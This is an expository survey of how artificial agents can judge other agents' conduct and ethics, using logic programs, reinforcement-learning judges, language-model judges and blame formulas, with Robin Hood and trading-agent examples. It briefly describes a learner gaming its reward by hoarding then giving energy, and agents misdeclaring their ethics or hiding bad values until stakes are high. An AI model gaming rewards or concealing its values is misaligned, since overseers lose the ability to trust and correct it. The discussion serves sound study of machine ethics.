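Cointe and colleagues also wrote a working program in Answer Set Programming, a language in which a solver derives conclusions from the facts and rules a programmer states. The program's main character is a Robin Hood with six ranked principles, whereas the version that compared a gift with courting Marian had only one.

The Robin Hood agent believes that Paul is poor, Prince John is rich, Marian is unmarried and he himself is not poor. He desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. In the program, an agent can give only if it is not poor, so Robin Hood can give. A value support defines giving as generous, and stealing and taxing as not generous. A moral rule defines a generous act towards a poor person as moral. The goodness process computes that giving to Paul is moral and taxing him is immoral.

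The top three principles in Robin Hood's ranking, which Boissier and colleagues explain in words, are enough to determine the judgement. The first, perfect act, requires an act to be possible, desired and moral, with nothing against it. The second, duty without regret, allows a possible, moral act with no immoral consequences, even though the agent does not desire it. The third, desire without regret, allows a possible, desired act with no immoral consequences.

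| Action | Perfect act | Duty without regret | Desire without regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | false | true | false |
| Steal from Prince John | false | false | true |
| Steal from Peter | false | false | true |
| Court Marian | false | false | true |
| Wait | false | false | false |

No action is perfect, because Robin Hood doesn't desire the only moral one. The program therefore tests for duty without regret and selects the gift to Paul, the only action that satisfies it.

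The ranking does matter here. If Robin Hood preferred desire without regret to duty without regret, the gift would be eliminated. Courting Marian and the two thefts would then tie on every remaining principle, leaving him with a three-way dilemma.

The table also shows how much depends on what the programmer wrote. Stealing from Prince John counts as having no immoral consequences because the moral rule covers only acts towards the poor. Anyone who thinks theft is wrong regardless of the victim would have to add a rule.

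When Robin Hood judges others, the program classes any act outside his own set of rightful actions as unethical. It classes Little John's gift to Peter this way because Little John and Robin Hood disagree about who is poor. An agent that merely waits gets the same verdict, and so would Prince John for taxing Paul, although a separate test for moral actions can distinguish taxing from waiting. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightfulness. The model also judges actions one at a time, so a trading agent using it could assess one cancelled order but would have trouble with a pattern of orders spread over a morning.

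### Judges that train other agents

A judge's verdict can also shape what the judged agent does next. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually comes to favour those that earn more. A programmer normally writes a formula for the reward, but in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (Chaput, 2022), the reward comes from other agents that judge the learning agent's actions.

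The setting is a simulated neighbourhood that shares electricity. Each learner represents a building, and the smaller version has 20 households, five offices and a school. Every hour, a learner decides, among other things, how much energy to consume, store, give away or buy from the national network. Each of four moral values has its own judge: security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability.

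One type of judge is a cut-down version of the model by Cointe and colleagues. It keeps the value supports and moral rules but has no ranked principles. The judge splits an action into its components and grades each one moral, immoral or neutral. For example, under a rule belonging to environmental sustainability, buying at most 100 watts from the national network is moral and buying more is immoral. The judge then calculates a score:

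score = moral grades / (moral grades + immoral grades)

If every grade is neutral, the score is 0.5. The learner's reward is the average of all the judges' scores. In Chaput's example, two judges assess an action with three components. The first judge grades them moral, neutral and neutral, which gives 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The second grades them immoral, immoral and moral, which gives 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The reward is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3.

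The average is a crude substitute for a theory of the right. Two judges that each gave 2/3 would produce the same reward as this pair, which disagreed sharply. Another part of Chaput's thesis therefore gives learners the separate scores, so that they can recognise a dilemma and ask their users how to settle it. Hard thresholds can also hide improvement from a learner. One that cuts its purchases from 2,000 watts to 200 gets no extra reward under the rule above, because both amounts exceed 100.

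Chaput's second type of judge weighs arguments. Its designer draws a graph in which some arguments count for the learner, some count against it, and some attack other arguments. Suppose that "the agent did not consume too much" counts in the learner's favour. "It consumed more than the average" attacks that argument, and "it had been short of energy for several steps" attacks the argument about the average. If all three apply, the judge accepts the argument about the shortage because nothing attacks it. It then discards the argument about the average and accepts the one in the learner's favour. The balance of accepted arguments for and against the learner determines the score.

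This structure helps when a learner finds a way to earn rewards without behaving well. Chaput describes an agent that hoards energy in one step to give it away in the next and earn credit for generosity. Its rewards might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, and a designer could not tell why from the numbers alone. With a record of which arguments applied, the designer could find the reason and then add an argument about earlier hoarding that attacks the argument about giving.

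*A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that learners adapted their behaviour to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed during the run. Because judge and learner are separate, a regulator can also revise a judge without directly modifying the learner. But the experiments tested whether learners complied with rules the researchers had written. Good behaviour in cases the rules didn't foresee would be stronger evidence. The method also requires access to the learner's training, so a fund could use it to train its own trading agent but not someone else's.

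### Asking a language model for a verdict

A language model can judge conduct without formal rules, because a designer can describe the conduct in ordinary words and ask the model to judge it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, built such judges into a simulated village. They wanted to see whether agents would develop the social pattern the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, where obligations are strongest towards close kin and weaken with social distance.

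The village has 18 agents: two families of six and six agents without family ties. In each of 30 rounds, they form communities, discuss who should produce what, work and share the goods. Each agent then reviews how the others behaved. It first rates their actions from 1 to 5 on five scales, such as whether an action helped or harmed the reviewer and whether it showed respect. A module that Ji and colleagues call the Ethical Resonator then prompts the language model for an overall moral judgement of each agent. If every agent judges all the others, there are 18 × 17 = 306 judgements a round, or 9,180 in a full run.

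The prompt contains a summary of the other agent's actions, the judge's own ratings of them, the judge's family and possessions, and how close the judge feels to each agent. It also contains a number, drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5, for the judge's "ethical-judgmental bias", which affects how strict the judge is. The model must return one or two sentences of moral evaluation and one of three labels: *approbatory* for praise, *repressive* for condemnation or *restorative* for an attitude aimed at correction.

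These labels describe how the judge responds to the other agent more than whether an act was right. Two judges could agree that an agent had shirked its work, yet one might condemn it and the other try to correct it. Cointe and colleagues' program would give both judges the same verdict if they had the same beliefs and ethics, and would leave the response to a later decision.

Telling a judging agent about its family makes sense in a study of kinship, since Ji and colleagues wanted to reproduce partial judgement, among other things. In a market, the same kind of information would create a conflict of interest, so a fund whose agent judges sellers should consider carefully whether to include its own investments in those sellers in the prompt.

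The verdicts were linked to later relationships in some models but not all. Each agent keeps a score from 1 to 5 for how close it feels to every other agent. With DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the moral judgements were statistically associated with these scores (coefficients of 0.57 and 0.19). With GPT-4o-mini, the coefficient was close to zero and rose to 0.50 only when the researchers removed the five-scale ratings. GPT-4o-mini's moral verdicts may have added little to what the ratings already contained. An agent can therefore produce a fluent moral judgement with little bearing on how it treats others.

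Ji and colleagues' simulation shows that a prompted judge can run for many rounds inside a group of agents. They did not set out to test whether its verdicts were correct, which would require cases with known answers.

### Explanation, breadth and hand-coding

The designs differ in what conduct they can assess, what a person can learn from a verdict and how much somebody has to write beforehand.

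| | Logic program (Cointe and colleagues) | Training judges (Chaput) | Prompted model (Ji and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Which principles each action passed or failed | Grades for each component, or a list of accepted arguments | One or two generated sentences |
| Breadth | Actions defined in the program | Actions and measurements in one simulator | Conduct that somebody can describe in words |
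| Hand-coding | Values, rules, principles and their order | Values, rules or arguments, and the scoring method | The prompt, the context it supplies and the labels |

The logic program gives the best explanations, because it displays the steps that produced the verdict. The reason a language model gives may not be what led it to its label, even if it sounds more helpful. If a seller disputes a verdict, the owner of a logic-based judge can point to the rule that decided it, while the owner of a prompted judge can only vary the description and see whether the verdict changes.

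A language model is much better suited than a rule-based system to judging a wide range of conduct. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out that designers of rule-based systems must decide in advance which rules to include, so their systems struggle with situations that nobody anticipated. If a trading agent invents a new way to mislead the market, the existing rules may not cover it. A language model could recognise that the new method resembles older forms of deception, though it might also mistake an innocent strategy for deception.

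A designer can reduce the hand-coding and still keep explicit rules. In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021) present a judge that checks customer-service chats against a company's code of ethics. When it has no rule for a case, a human expert labels the case ethical or unethical, and a learning program derives a general rule from the labelled examples. In their demonstration, a customer asks about a product's features and the chat agent replies that the product is environmentally friendly. The judge has learned that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan irrelevant to the question, so it labels the reply unethical.

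The demonstration also exposes a danger, because the judge treats missing information about the slogan's relevance as proof that it was irrelevant. Adding the fact that the slogan was relevant removes the verdict. Dyoub and colleagues call this default safe, and it may be when the only consequence is a warning to the company's own chat agent. If the consequence were a report against another company's agent, the same default would amount to presuming guilt. Their system could also translate only simple sentences into logic, and they had tested it on very few examples.

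Prompting leaves implicit some of what a logic programmer writes down. Ji and colleagues never specified what makes an action deserve condemnation, so the model had to take its standard from its training and from hints in the prompt.

Nallur found no agreement on how to validate any of these methods. Researchers often test a program on a famous dilemma, but people disagree about the right answers to famous dilemmas. For an agent that judges trading agents, a better test would be a large set of ordinary cases on which experienced people mostly agree. Until such a test exists for a given task, it seems sensible to let the language model describe and flag conduct, and to use explicit rules for verdicts that have serious consequences and that somebody has to defend.

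### From a wrong act to a blameworthy agent

All these judges assess conduct, but an agent that does something wrong may deserve little blame. Boissier and colleagues summarise a psychological model by Malle and colleagues of how people decide how much blame somebody deserves. People notice a norm violation, establish who caused it and ask whether it was intentional. If it was, they consider the reasons, blaming the person more for selfish ones and less for self-defence.

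Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn part of this into a number between 0 and 1. Their degree of blameworthiness depends on how much the agent could have reduced the chance of a bad outcome and on what it would have cost the agent to do so. Suppose that the agent performed action *a* and could have performed *a′* instead. The first ingredient is the difference in risk:

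δ(*a*, *a′*) = max(0, Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a′*))

The second is the extra cost of the alternative, *c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), which may include effort, time, danger or distress. Blameworthiness relative to *a′* is then

*db*(*a*, *a′*) = δ(*a*, *a′*) × [*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*.

The person applying the formula chooses *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. A larger *N* makes cost count for less. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

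In a hypothetical case, a fund sells a large block of shares at once and drives the price down by more than five per cent. Selling everything at once had a 0.9 chance of causing such a fall and cost the fund nothing extra, and *N* is 100. The fund could have sold slowly over the day instead, which would have cost it 30 on an ordinary day and 90 on a day when all its clients want their money back by evening. Selling half immediately would have cost it 10 on an ordinary day and 40 on a day of withdrawals.

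| Alternative | Chance of the fall | δ | Blame on an ordinary day | Blame on the urgent day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell slowly | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 70/100 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 10/100 = 0.07 |
| Sell half now | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 90/100 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 60/100 = 0.24 |

The fund's blameworthiness is 0.49 on the ordinary day and 0.24 on the urgent one. The clients' demands excuse it from selling slowly, but they don't fully excuse it from trying the half measure. But the result depends on *N*. If the judge sets *N* at 1,000, the urgent sale scores 0.7 × 910/1,000, or about 0.64. Two judges who agree on every fact can therefore reach very different scores because one gives more weight to costs.

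Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately for each outcome. In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2. Somebody who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever would have required no sacrifice, 0.8 for the sixth.

The formula does not determine which outcomes are bad. If Bob could have shot Tom and did not, Bob's "blameworthiness" for Tom being alive is 1. A judge therefore needs a theory of the good before it can use the formula.

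The judge must also decide whose probabilities to use. If the fund's agent believed that selling everything at once was no riskier than selling slowly or in halves, then δ is zero under the agent's own probabilities, and so is the blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject this excuse when the belief was unreasonable. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe to drive, and a doctor may not know about a dangerous side effect because he never read the warning. In such cases they would use the probabilities the agent ought to have had. For a trading program, the judge must then ask what the developer should have built into the program's model of the market.

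The degree of blameworthiness does not account for intention, which therefore needs a separate definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had it known that its action would not affect that outcome. This fits spoofing well, because a spoofer would not place its false orders if they had no effect on what other traders believed. A trader that cancels an order because the news has changed would have placed it anyway. The order book may look identical in both cases, so the judge needs evidence about the agents' goals.

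The formula also fails when many agents cause harm together. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman overfishes, almost certain that ten others will too. None could have changed the outcome much alone, so each has a blameworthiness close to zero, although as a group they clearly destroyed the stock.

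Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first calculate a group's blame, based on how far the group could have lowered the risk by coordinating and how burdensome that would have been. They then divide the blame among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each member adds to the total across every order in which the members could join the group.

Suppose two sellers have a group blameworthiness of 0.8 for a crash, while the first seller alone has 0.2 and the second alone has 0. The first seller adds 0.2 if it joins the group first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.5. The second seller adds 0 or 0.6, so its share is 0.3. These shares assume that the sellers could have coordinated at a reasonable cost. If they were rivals with no way of communicating, the pair's blameworthiness would be only the first seller's 0.2, and that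 seller would bear all of it.

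## Judging an agent whose beliefs or ethics differ

The program playing Robin Hood condemned Little John for giving money to Peter. Both outlaws think it right to give to the poor, and they disagreed only about who is poor. An agent that judges strangers will often make this kind of mistake, because it sees what they did but not what they believed or valued. Cointe and colleagues therefore classify judgements by how much of the other agent's reasoning the judge uses instead of its own.

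In a blind judgement, the judge knows only what the other agent did, and assesses it using its own beliefs and ethics. In a partially informed judgement, the judge knows one part of the other agent's reasoning: its situation (its beliefs, desires and available actions), its theory of the good, or its theory of the right. In a fully informed judgement, the judge knows all three parts and uses nothing of its own.

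| Kind of judgement | Beliefs and desires | Values and moral rules | Principles and their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | judge's | judge's | judge's |
| Knowing the situation | other's | judge's | judge's |
| Knowing the theory of the good | judge's | other's | judge's |
| Knowing the theory of the right | judge's | judge's | other's |
| Fully informed | other's | other's | other's |

The table shows the simplest version of each kind. A judge that knows two parts can put in both.

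### Little John's gift

Robin Hood's verdict on Little John was blind because it relied on Robin Hood's own beliefs that Paul is poor and Peter is rich. Cointe and colleagues then replaced these with Little John's beliefs that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Robin Hood's rule in favour of generosity to the poor now covers the gift to Peter, so the program judges Little John ethical. Robin Hood's values and principles are the same in both runs.

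Language models can make this substitution too. Psychologists test for it with false-belief tasks. In a typical one, somebody leaves the room, an object is moved, and the test-taker must say where that person will look for it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how models solve such tasks, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of the model's internal components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. Much of this machinery seems to be general rather than specific to minds, but that doesn't matter if the aim is only to get the right answer about Little John. It is harder to find out what he believed in the first place.

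The reversed verdict may also excuse Little John too easily. Suppose Peter was wearing a silk coat and Little John never looked. If the program uses Little John's beliefs, it cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a careless one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner refused to excuse a drunk driver who sincerely thinks he is safe, and the same reasoning suggests running the program again with the beliefs a careful agent would have had. A seller that crashes a share price because it never checked the order book would fail that run, although it would pass when judged by its own beliefs.

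### Facts, values or principles

A blind verdict of "unethical" does not show why the two agents disagree. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge this about their own model, in which the agents may differ in their assessment of the situation, their theory of the good or their theory of the right. The cause affects what the judge's owner should do next. Better data can correct a seller that has its facts wrong, but not one that sees nothing wrong with spoofing. A seller that agrees spoofing is bad, but holds that saving its client from ruin excused it, differs from the judge only in its principles.

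A judge that knows enough about another agent can look for the cause of their disagreement by replacing its own beliefs or ethics with the other agent's, one at a time, and seeing which replacement reverses its verdict. For Little John, replacing the beliefs is enough, but sometimes neither replacement is enough alone. Suppose a fund's agent disapproves of investing in either nuclear or gas power, and sees another agent buy shares in a company that runs nuclear plants. The buyer wrongly believes that the company burns gas, and its ethics forbids nuclear power but accepts gas. The fund's agent would approve of the purchase only if it adopted both the buyer's belief and the buyer's ethics.

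- **The judge puts in only the buyer's beliefs:** the company burns gas, which the judge's own ethics forbids, so the purchase is wrong.
- **The judge puts in only the buyer's values:** the company runs nuclear plants, which the buyer's ethics forbids, so the purchase is still wrong.
- **The judge puts in both:** the company burns gas, the buyer's ethics accepts gas, and the purchase is right.

The two agents disagree about the facts and about values, and neither disagreement alone would have changed the verdict. To be sure of catching such cases, a judge has to try every combination of its own and the other agent's beliefs, values and principles, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs. This takes a logic program almost no computation once it has all three from the other agent.

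### The consistent villain

The more a judge uses the other agent's beliefs and ethics, the less the verdict depends on the judge's own ethics, and a fully informed judgement does not depend on them at all. In Cointe and colleagues' program, Prince John desires to be rich. Suppose he also has a single moral rule, that whatever enriches a prince is moral. Taxing Paul is then possible, desired and moral, with nothing against it. It satisfies even the demanding principle of the perfect act, so a fully informed judge has to call it rightful.

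A fully informed verdict establishes only whether an agent followed its own ethics, though that can still be worth knowing. A fund marketed as green may publish its investment rules, and another fund's agent can check its trades against those rules even if it disagrees with them. If the trades break the rules, the green fund has misled its clients or lost control of its agent, whatever anyone thinks about renewable energy. If the trades comply, the other fund has learned little about whether to cooperate with the green fund.

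In *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) imagine a non-violent agent that watches another use violence and plead self-defence. The first agent may fully understand the other's rules and principle without accepting them. Cointe and colleagues say that comparing the two ethics this way does not make either one good or bad in absolute terms. This is a reasonable way to describe a disagreement, but the non-violent agent also needs its owner's values to decide whether to work with the other agent. When choosing partners, a sensible default is to judge the other agent's conduct by the owner's values and principles, but on the basis of the other agent's beliefs, provided they were reasonable.

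### Duties attached to a role

That default gives bad results when the other agent has duties that the judge lacks. Suppose an insurer's agent asks a hospital's agent about a patient's illness, and the hospital's agent refuses to answer. If the insurer's agent has a rule against withholding information from business partners, it will condemn the refusal. It would reach the opposite verdict if it used the code of medical ethics, which requires confidentiality. Cointe and colleagues illustrate the use of another agent's theory of the good with the example of judging a physician by a medical code.

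A role can also make an agent's duties stricter. Under article 31 of the French code of medical ethics, which Cointe and colleagues quote, physicians must avoid any act likely to discredit the profession, even outside their work. A physician who makes a drunken scene in a restaurant might break this rule, while a trader who does the same might break no rule.

Judging by role is harder to abuse than judging by an agent's personal ethics, because a physician cannot rewrite the medical code as Prince John could write his own rule. But an agent can claim a role it does not have. Market makers, for example, are traders that constantly offer to buy and sell, and they legitimately cancel many orders as prices move. A spoofer would gain a lot by passing for one. The judge therefore needs to confirm the role with someone other than the agent. Boissier and colleagues suggest that an organisation could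 reserve a role's privileges for agents that comply with its ethics, so that only those following the medical code could see patients' data. A register of those agents would also tell a judge which code to apply.

A professional code may be bad. If a trade association's code lets debt collectors threaten debtors' families, an agent that follows it still does wrong by most people's standards. Whoever owns the judging agent has to decide which roles justify different duties, and information about the collectors can't settle that.

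### Friar Tuck's stricter rule

Two agents can also share a value but differ in how far they take it. In a later version of the Robin Hood story, Little John has a rule that stealing from the poor is immoral. Friar Tuck has the same rules, except that his rule on stealing says that stealing from anyone is immoral, so anyone who follows it also follows Little John's.

Cointe and colleagues asked in 2017 whether Little John should count Tuck as fully ethical. By Little John's rules he should, since Tuck never robs the poor and accepts the same duty to give to them. But Tuck judges it immoral when Little John robs a rich man. Only Tuck disapproves of the other, even though each outlaw follows his own ethics perfectly and would pass a fully informed judgement. Similarly, a fund that refuses to invest in any arms manufacturer will object to some purchases by a fund that avoids only makers of landmines,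 but the second fund will have no objection to the first's purchases.

One-sided approval matters when agents choose partners, since Little John may be happy to have Tuck along but Tuck may refuse to come. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) proposes that two agents can cooperate if every intermediate and final state they bring about is acceptable to both. Tuck and Little John can give alms together, but they cannot rob a rich man to pay for the alms, because Tuck objects to that intermediate step. They can therefore work together on some tasks without settling their disagreement about theft.

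### Agents without a common vocabulary

Tuck and Little John at least mean the same thing by "stealing", because Cointe and colleagues treat the list of values and moral grades as common knowledge among the agents in their model. They leave the case of agents that use different vocabularies to later work.

Agents built by different companies may use the same word for different values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal distribution of the workload. Suppose two agents share 100 customer requests, 80 of which came from the first agent's customers. The first agent should handle about 80 if fairness means balanced give and take, but each should handle 50 if it means equal work. Both agents could sincerely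 call fairness their highest value and still condemn each other's proposed division of the requests.

Informed judgement does not automatically remove the confusion. If the judge uses the other agent's rule that fair divisions are moral, but keeps its own definition of "fair", it will return the wrong verdict with no sign of the error. In Cointe and colleagues' model, the judge would also have to use the other agent's value supports, which link each value to particular actions. These supports are written in terms of actions and beliefs, such as "handling a request", so the two agents still need some terms in common.

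*Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that two systems of concepts can divide the same subject matter so differently that their users cannot agree on concepts, let alone values. One of its examples is how young children understand liquids. A small child may think that pouring juice into a taller glass makes more juice. If an adult divides a bottle equally between a tall glass and a wide one, the child will protest that the split is unfair. The child and the adult both want equal shares, but a judge that ignored the difference in concepts would conclude that the child is greedy.

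*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) shows mathematically that an observer who ignores differences in concepts can make systematic errors in inferring another agent's values. Suppose a trading agent's data lists companies but not their subsidiaries, and it buys shares in a holding company that owns an arms manufacturer. Another trading agent with better data might infer that the buyer does not object to investing in arms, when the buyer has no way to represent the connection. The paper proposes inferring concepts and values together, and in its experiments people did something similar when they interpreted another's actions.

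Designers can partly remedy this by translating between the agents' vocabularies, which researchers on agreement between software agents have long regarded as a first step. They can also arrange values in a hierarchy, as Bonnet (2023) does in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, where generosity is a subvalue of benevolence. An agent that has no term for generosity could then still classify a gift as benevolent. Language-model agents start with an advantage because they share ordinary language, but two agents that both use the word "fair" may take longer to notice that they mean different things by it.

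### Measuring the distance between two ethics

An owner may want to know in advance how often their agent and another will disagree. Boissier and colleagues suggest giving agents functions that estimate how similar, compatible or complementary two ethics are, but do not define these functions.

Comparing each agent's most important value is an obvious method and a poor one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver choosing between two routes, each with a score for efficiency and one for sustainability. The scores are negative because they represent costs. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability:

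city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway, although efficiency matters more to the driver and the city route is more efficient. A second driver who also ranks efficiency first, but gives it four times the weight, would score the city route −9.2 and the motorway −9.6, and so would drive through the city.

A better method compares how two agents rank actual options. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) defines the *discordance* between two rankings as the share of ordered pairs of options on which they differ. Two rankings differ on a pair (*x*, *y*) when only one of them ranks *y* at least as high as *x*.

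For example, Little John and Tuck can give to a poor man, wait, rob a rich man or rob a poor man. Under their moral rules, each option is moral, neutral or immoral, and an option that no rule mentions is neutral. A bandit who cares only about money ranks the options by profit.

| | Best | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little John | give | wait, rob rich (tied) | | rob poor |
| Friar Tuck | give | wait | | rob rich, rob poor (tied) |
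| Bandit | rob rich | rob poor | wait | give |

Four options make 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. Little John and Tuck differ on two of them, so their discordance is 2/12, or about 0.17. Little John holds that robbing the rich is at least as good as waiting, and Tuck denies it. Tuck holds that robbing the poor is no worse than robbing the rich, and Little John denies it. The bandit differs from Little John on 9 of the 12 pairs (0.75) and from Tuck on 11 (0.92). This matches the impression that the two outlaws are close and the bandit is far from both.

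Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also apply discordance to one value at a time, which helps with the vocabulary problem. Two agents can each say which of two divisions of work is *fairer*, and separately which is *better* overall. If they disagree about which is fairer, they mean different things by "fair". If they agree about that but disagree about which is better, they share the concept and weigh it differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society nearly agrees on what its values mean, which they consider necessary for comparing value systems, and they cite medicine as a field where such agreement exists. Among trading agents of unknown origin, it would be wise to test this assumption first.

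The measure has several weaknesses. It depends on which options are listed. If the only options are to wait or to rob a rich man, Little John and Tuck differ on one of two pairs, and their discordance rises from 0.17 to 0.5. It also counts every pair equally, so a disagreement about murder counts the same as one about table manners. And because it is the same in both directions, it doesn't show that Tuck objects to Little John's conduct while Little John doesn't object to Tuck's. For choosing a partner, checking whether both agents accept every step of a particular task is more useful than measuring a general distance.

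Using any single number also means assuming that all the values involved can be measured on one scale. *Ethics2vec* (2025) starts from the concern that some goods may be incommensurable, and looks for a way to represent automatic agents' ethics as vectors. A vector can keep several values separate, but somebody still has to choose weights for them before ranking possible partners by how far their ethics are from the owner's.

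### Learning another agent's ethics by watching it

The discussion so far assumes that the judge knows the other agent's ethics. In practice, the judge would have to infer much of this from behaviour, which is hard. Boissier and colleagues point out that Little John cannot discover Tuck's general ban by checking whether Tuck follows Little John's own rule, because Tuck complies perfectly either way. Little John learns something only when Tuck has a chance to rob a rich man.

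Suppose Little John expects an agent without the general ban to take half of such chances. The probability that Tuck lets five in a row pass is then (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 1/32 if he has only the narrow rule, and 1 if he has the general ban, so the evidence favours the general ban by 32 to 1. But it equally favours any other explanation on which Tuck would never have robbed anyone, such as fear of the Sheriff.

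This ambiguity is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use an agent's behaviour to infer the rewards it seems to pursue. Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note in their work on individual agents. They therefore have experts compare options by each value first, and then they estimate how much weight an agent gives each one. Their method assumes that the agent chooses rationally and that everybody understands the values in a similar way. They tried it on two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers in a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

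Interaction makes an agent's motives harder to infer. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers a separate reward function for each agent from records of their joint behaviour, gives the example of an agent that approaches a shared resource. The agent may want the resource, or it may be responding to what it expects the others to do. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to separate an agent's own interests from its concern for others by modelling its reward as a combination of its own rewards and those of others, weighted by an unknown level of altruism. That level is close to what someone judging the agent's character would want to know, but an altruistic agent may still lie, since altruism is only one part of an ethics.

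An agent that judges another should also know how uncertain its judgment is. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that a statistical model can recover the values behind people's choices in economic games in some detail and with well-calibrated uncertainty, and suggests that artificial agents will need the same capacity. These games have known payoffs and few options, however, so inferring values is easier there than it would be in a market.

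Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how much a language-model agent's behaviour reveals about its ethics. They had Llama 3.1-8B play characters exploring a grid world. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of the nine moral outlooks in the game Dungeons & Dragons, which range from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". Starace and Soule then trained classifiers to identify both from over a million short sequences of behaviour. The classifiers identified the motive 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but the moral outlook only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

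They recognised evil characters more often than good ones, on average 43 per cent of the time against about 31. Starace and Soule explain this by arguing that betraying or robbing somebody has few innocent interpretations, whereas a helpful act may come from kindness, obedience to rules or calculation. If this holds generally, a judge will find it easier to recognise evil agents than to confirm that a well-behaved agent is good. Starace and Soule concede that the model's safety training may have made its evil characters artificially easy to recognise.

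The classifiers transferred badly to characters played by three other language models, with accuracy in identifying moral outlook falling to between 11 and 22 per cent. With Llama 3.3-70B, the classifier labelled 99 per cent of episodes "lawful good", whichever outlook the character had. If a fund trained a judge on agents built on one model and then used it on agents built on another, the judge might rate them as good regardless of their ethics.

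These figures probably understate what a stronger judge could do, since the classifier had only 21 million parameters. The labels also measured ethics only loosely. In one episode, a "chaotic evil" character refused a warden's offer of power and reported his abuse of prisoners, explaining that their sobs sounded urgent. This was scored as highly consistent with the character, although no observer could have inferred evil from it.

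A better classifier would still face a limit that Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Observers know exactly how each treatment turns out in ordinary patients. They want to know which treatment the AI would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. Two causal models fit everything that the observers have seen:

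| Good outcomes with blood pressure fixed | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If the first model is true | 20% | 80% |
| If the second model is true | 80% | 40% |

An AI that reasons with the first model would choose treatment 1, and one that reasons with the second would choose treatment 0, even though their past behaviour is identical. Observers can sometimes rule out particular decisions from past behaviour, especially if the new circumstances were common in the old data, but in this example they can rule out neither. Bellot and colleagues also show that nobody can infer from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. To know whether a seller thought it was harming other traders, a judge would need to know what the seller believed would have happened if it had acted differently.

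### Asking the other agent

The judge can also ask the other agent. Cointe and colleagues suggested in 2017 that agents might tell each other their ethics and beliefs directly. Tuck could then settle Little John's question in one sentence, and no one would have to wait for five rich men to pass. Starace and Soule also recommend dialogue to get past the limits of observation. In their experiments, some questions that characters asked, such as whether they could free captives, distinguished good characters from evil ones, but no single question separated good characters from neutral ones.

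But an agent that wants the judge's business has a reason to declare the ethics the judge wants to hear. Prince John could copy Little John's rules and present them as his own. Even an honest language-model agent may describe its ethics inaccurately, because the values it names when asked may not be the ones that shape its choices. A declaration in ordinary words also brings back the vocabulary problem, because "we treat counterparties fairly" commits a seller to very little until someone knows what the seller means by "fairly".

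Observation and testimony are more useful together. The judge can treat an agent's declared ethics as a hypothesis and test it by running a fully informed judgement with the declared values and principles. If Prince John declares Little John's rules and then taxes Paul, the judge can tell that his conduct fails the ethics he claimed without knowing what he really values. To make the test harder to evade, the judge can ask the other agent to rank concrete options before they trade, calculate the discordance with its owner's ranking, and later compare the answers with what the agent does. An agent hiding bad values could still behave well until the stakes were high enough, and neither its answers nor its record would reveal this.

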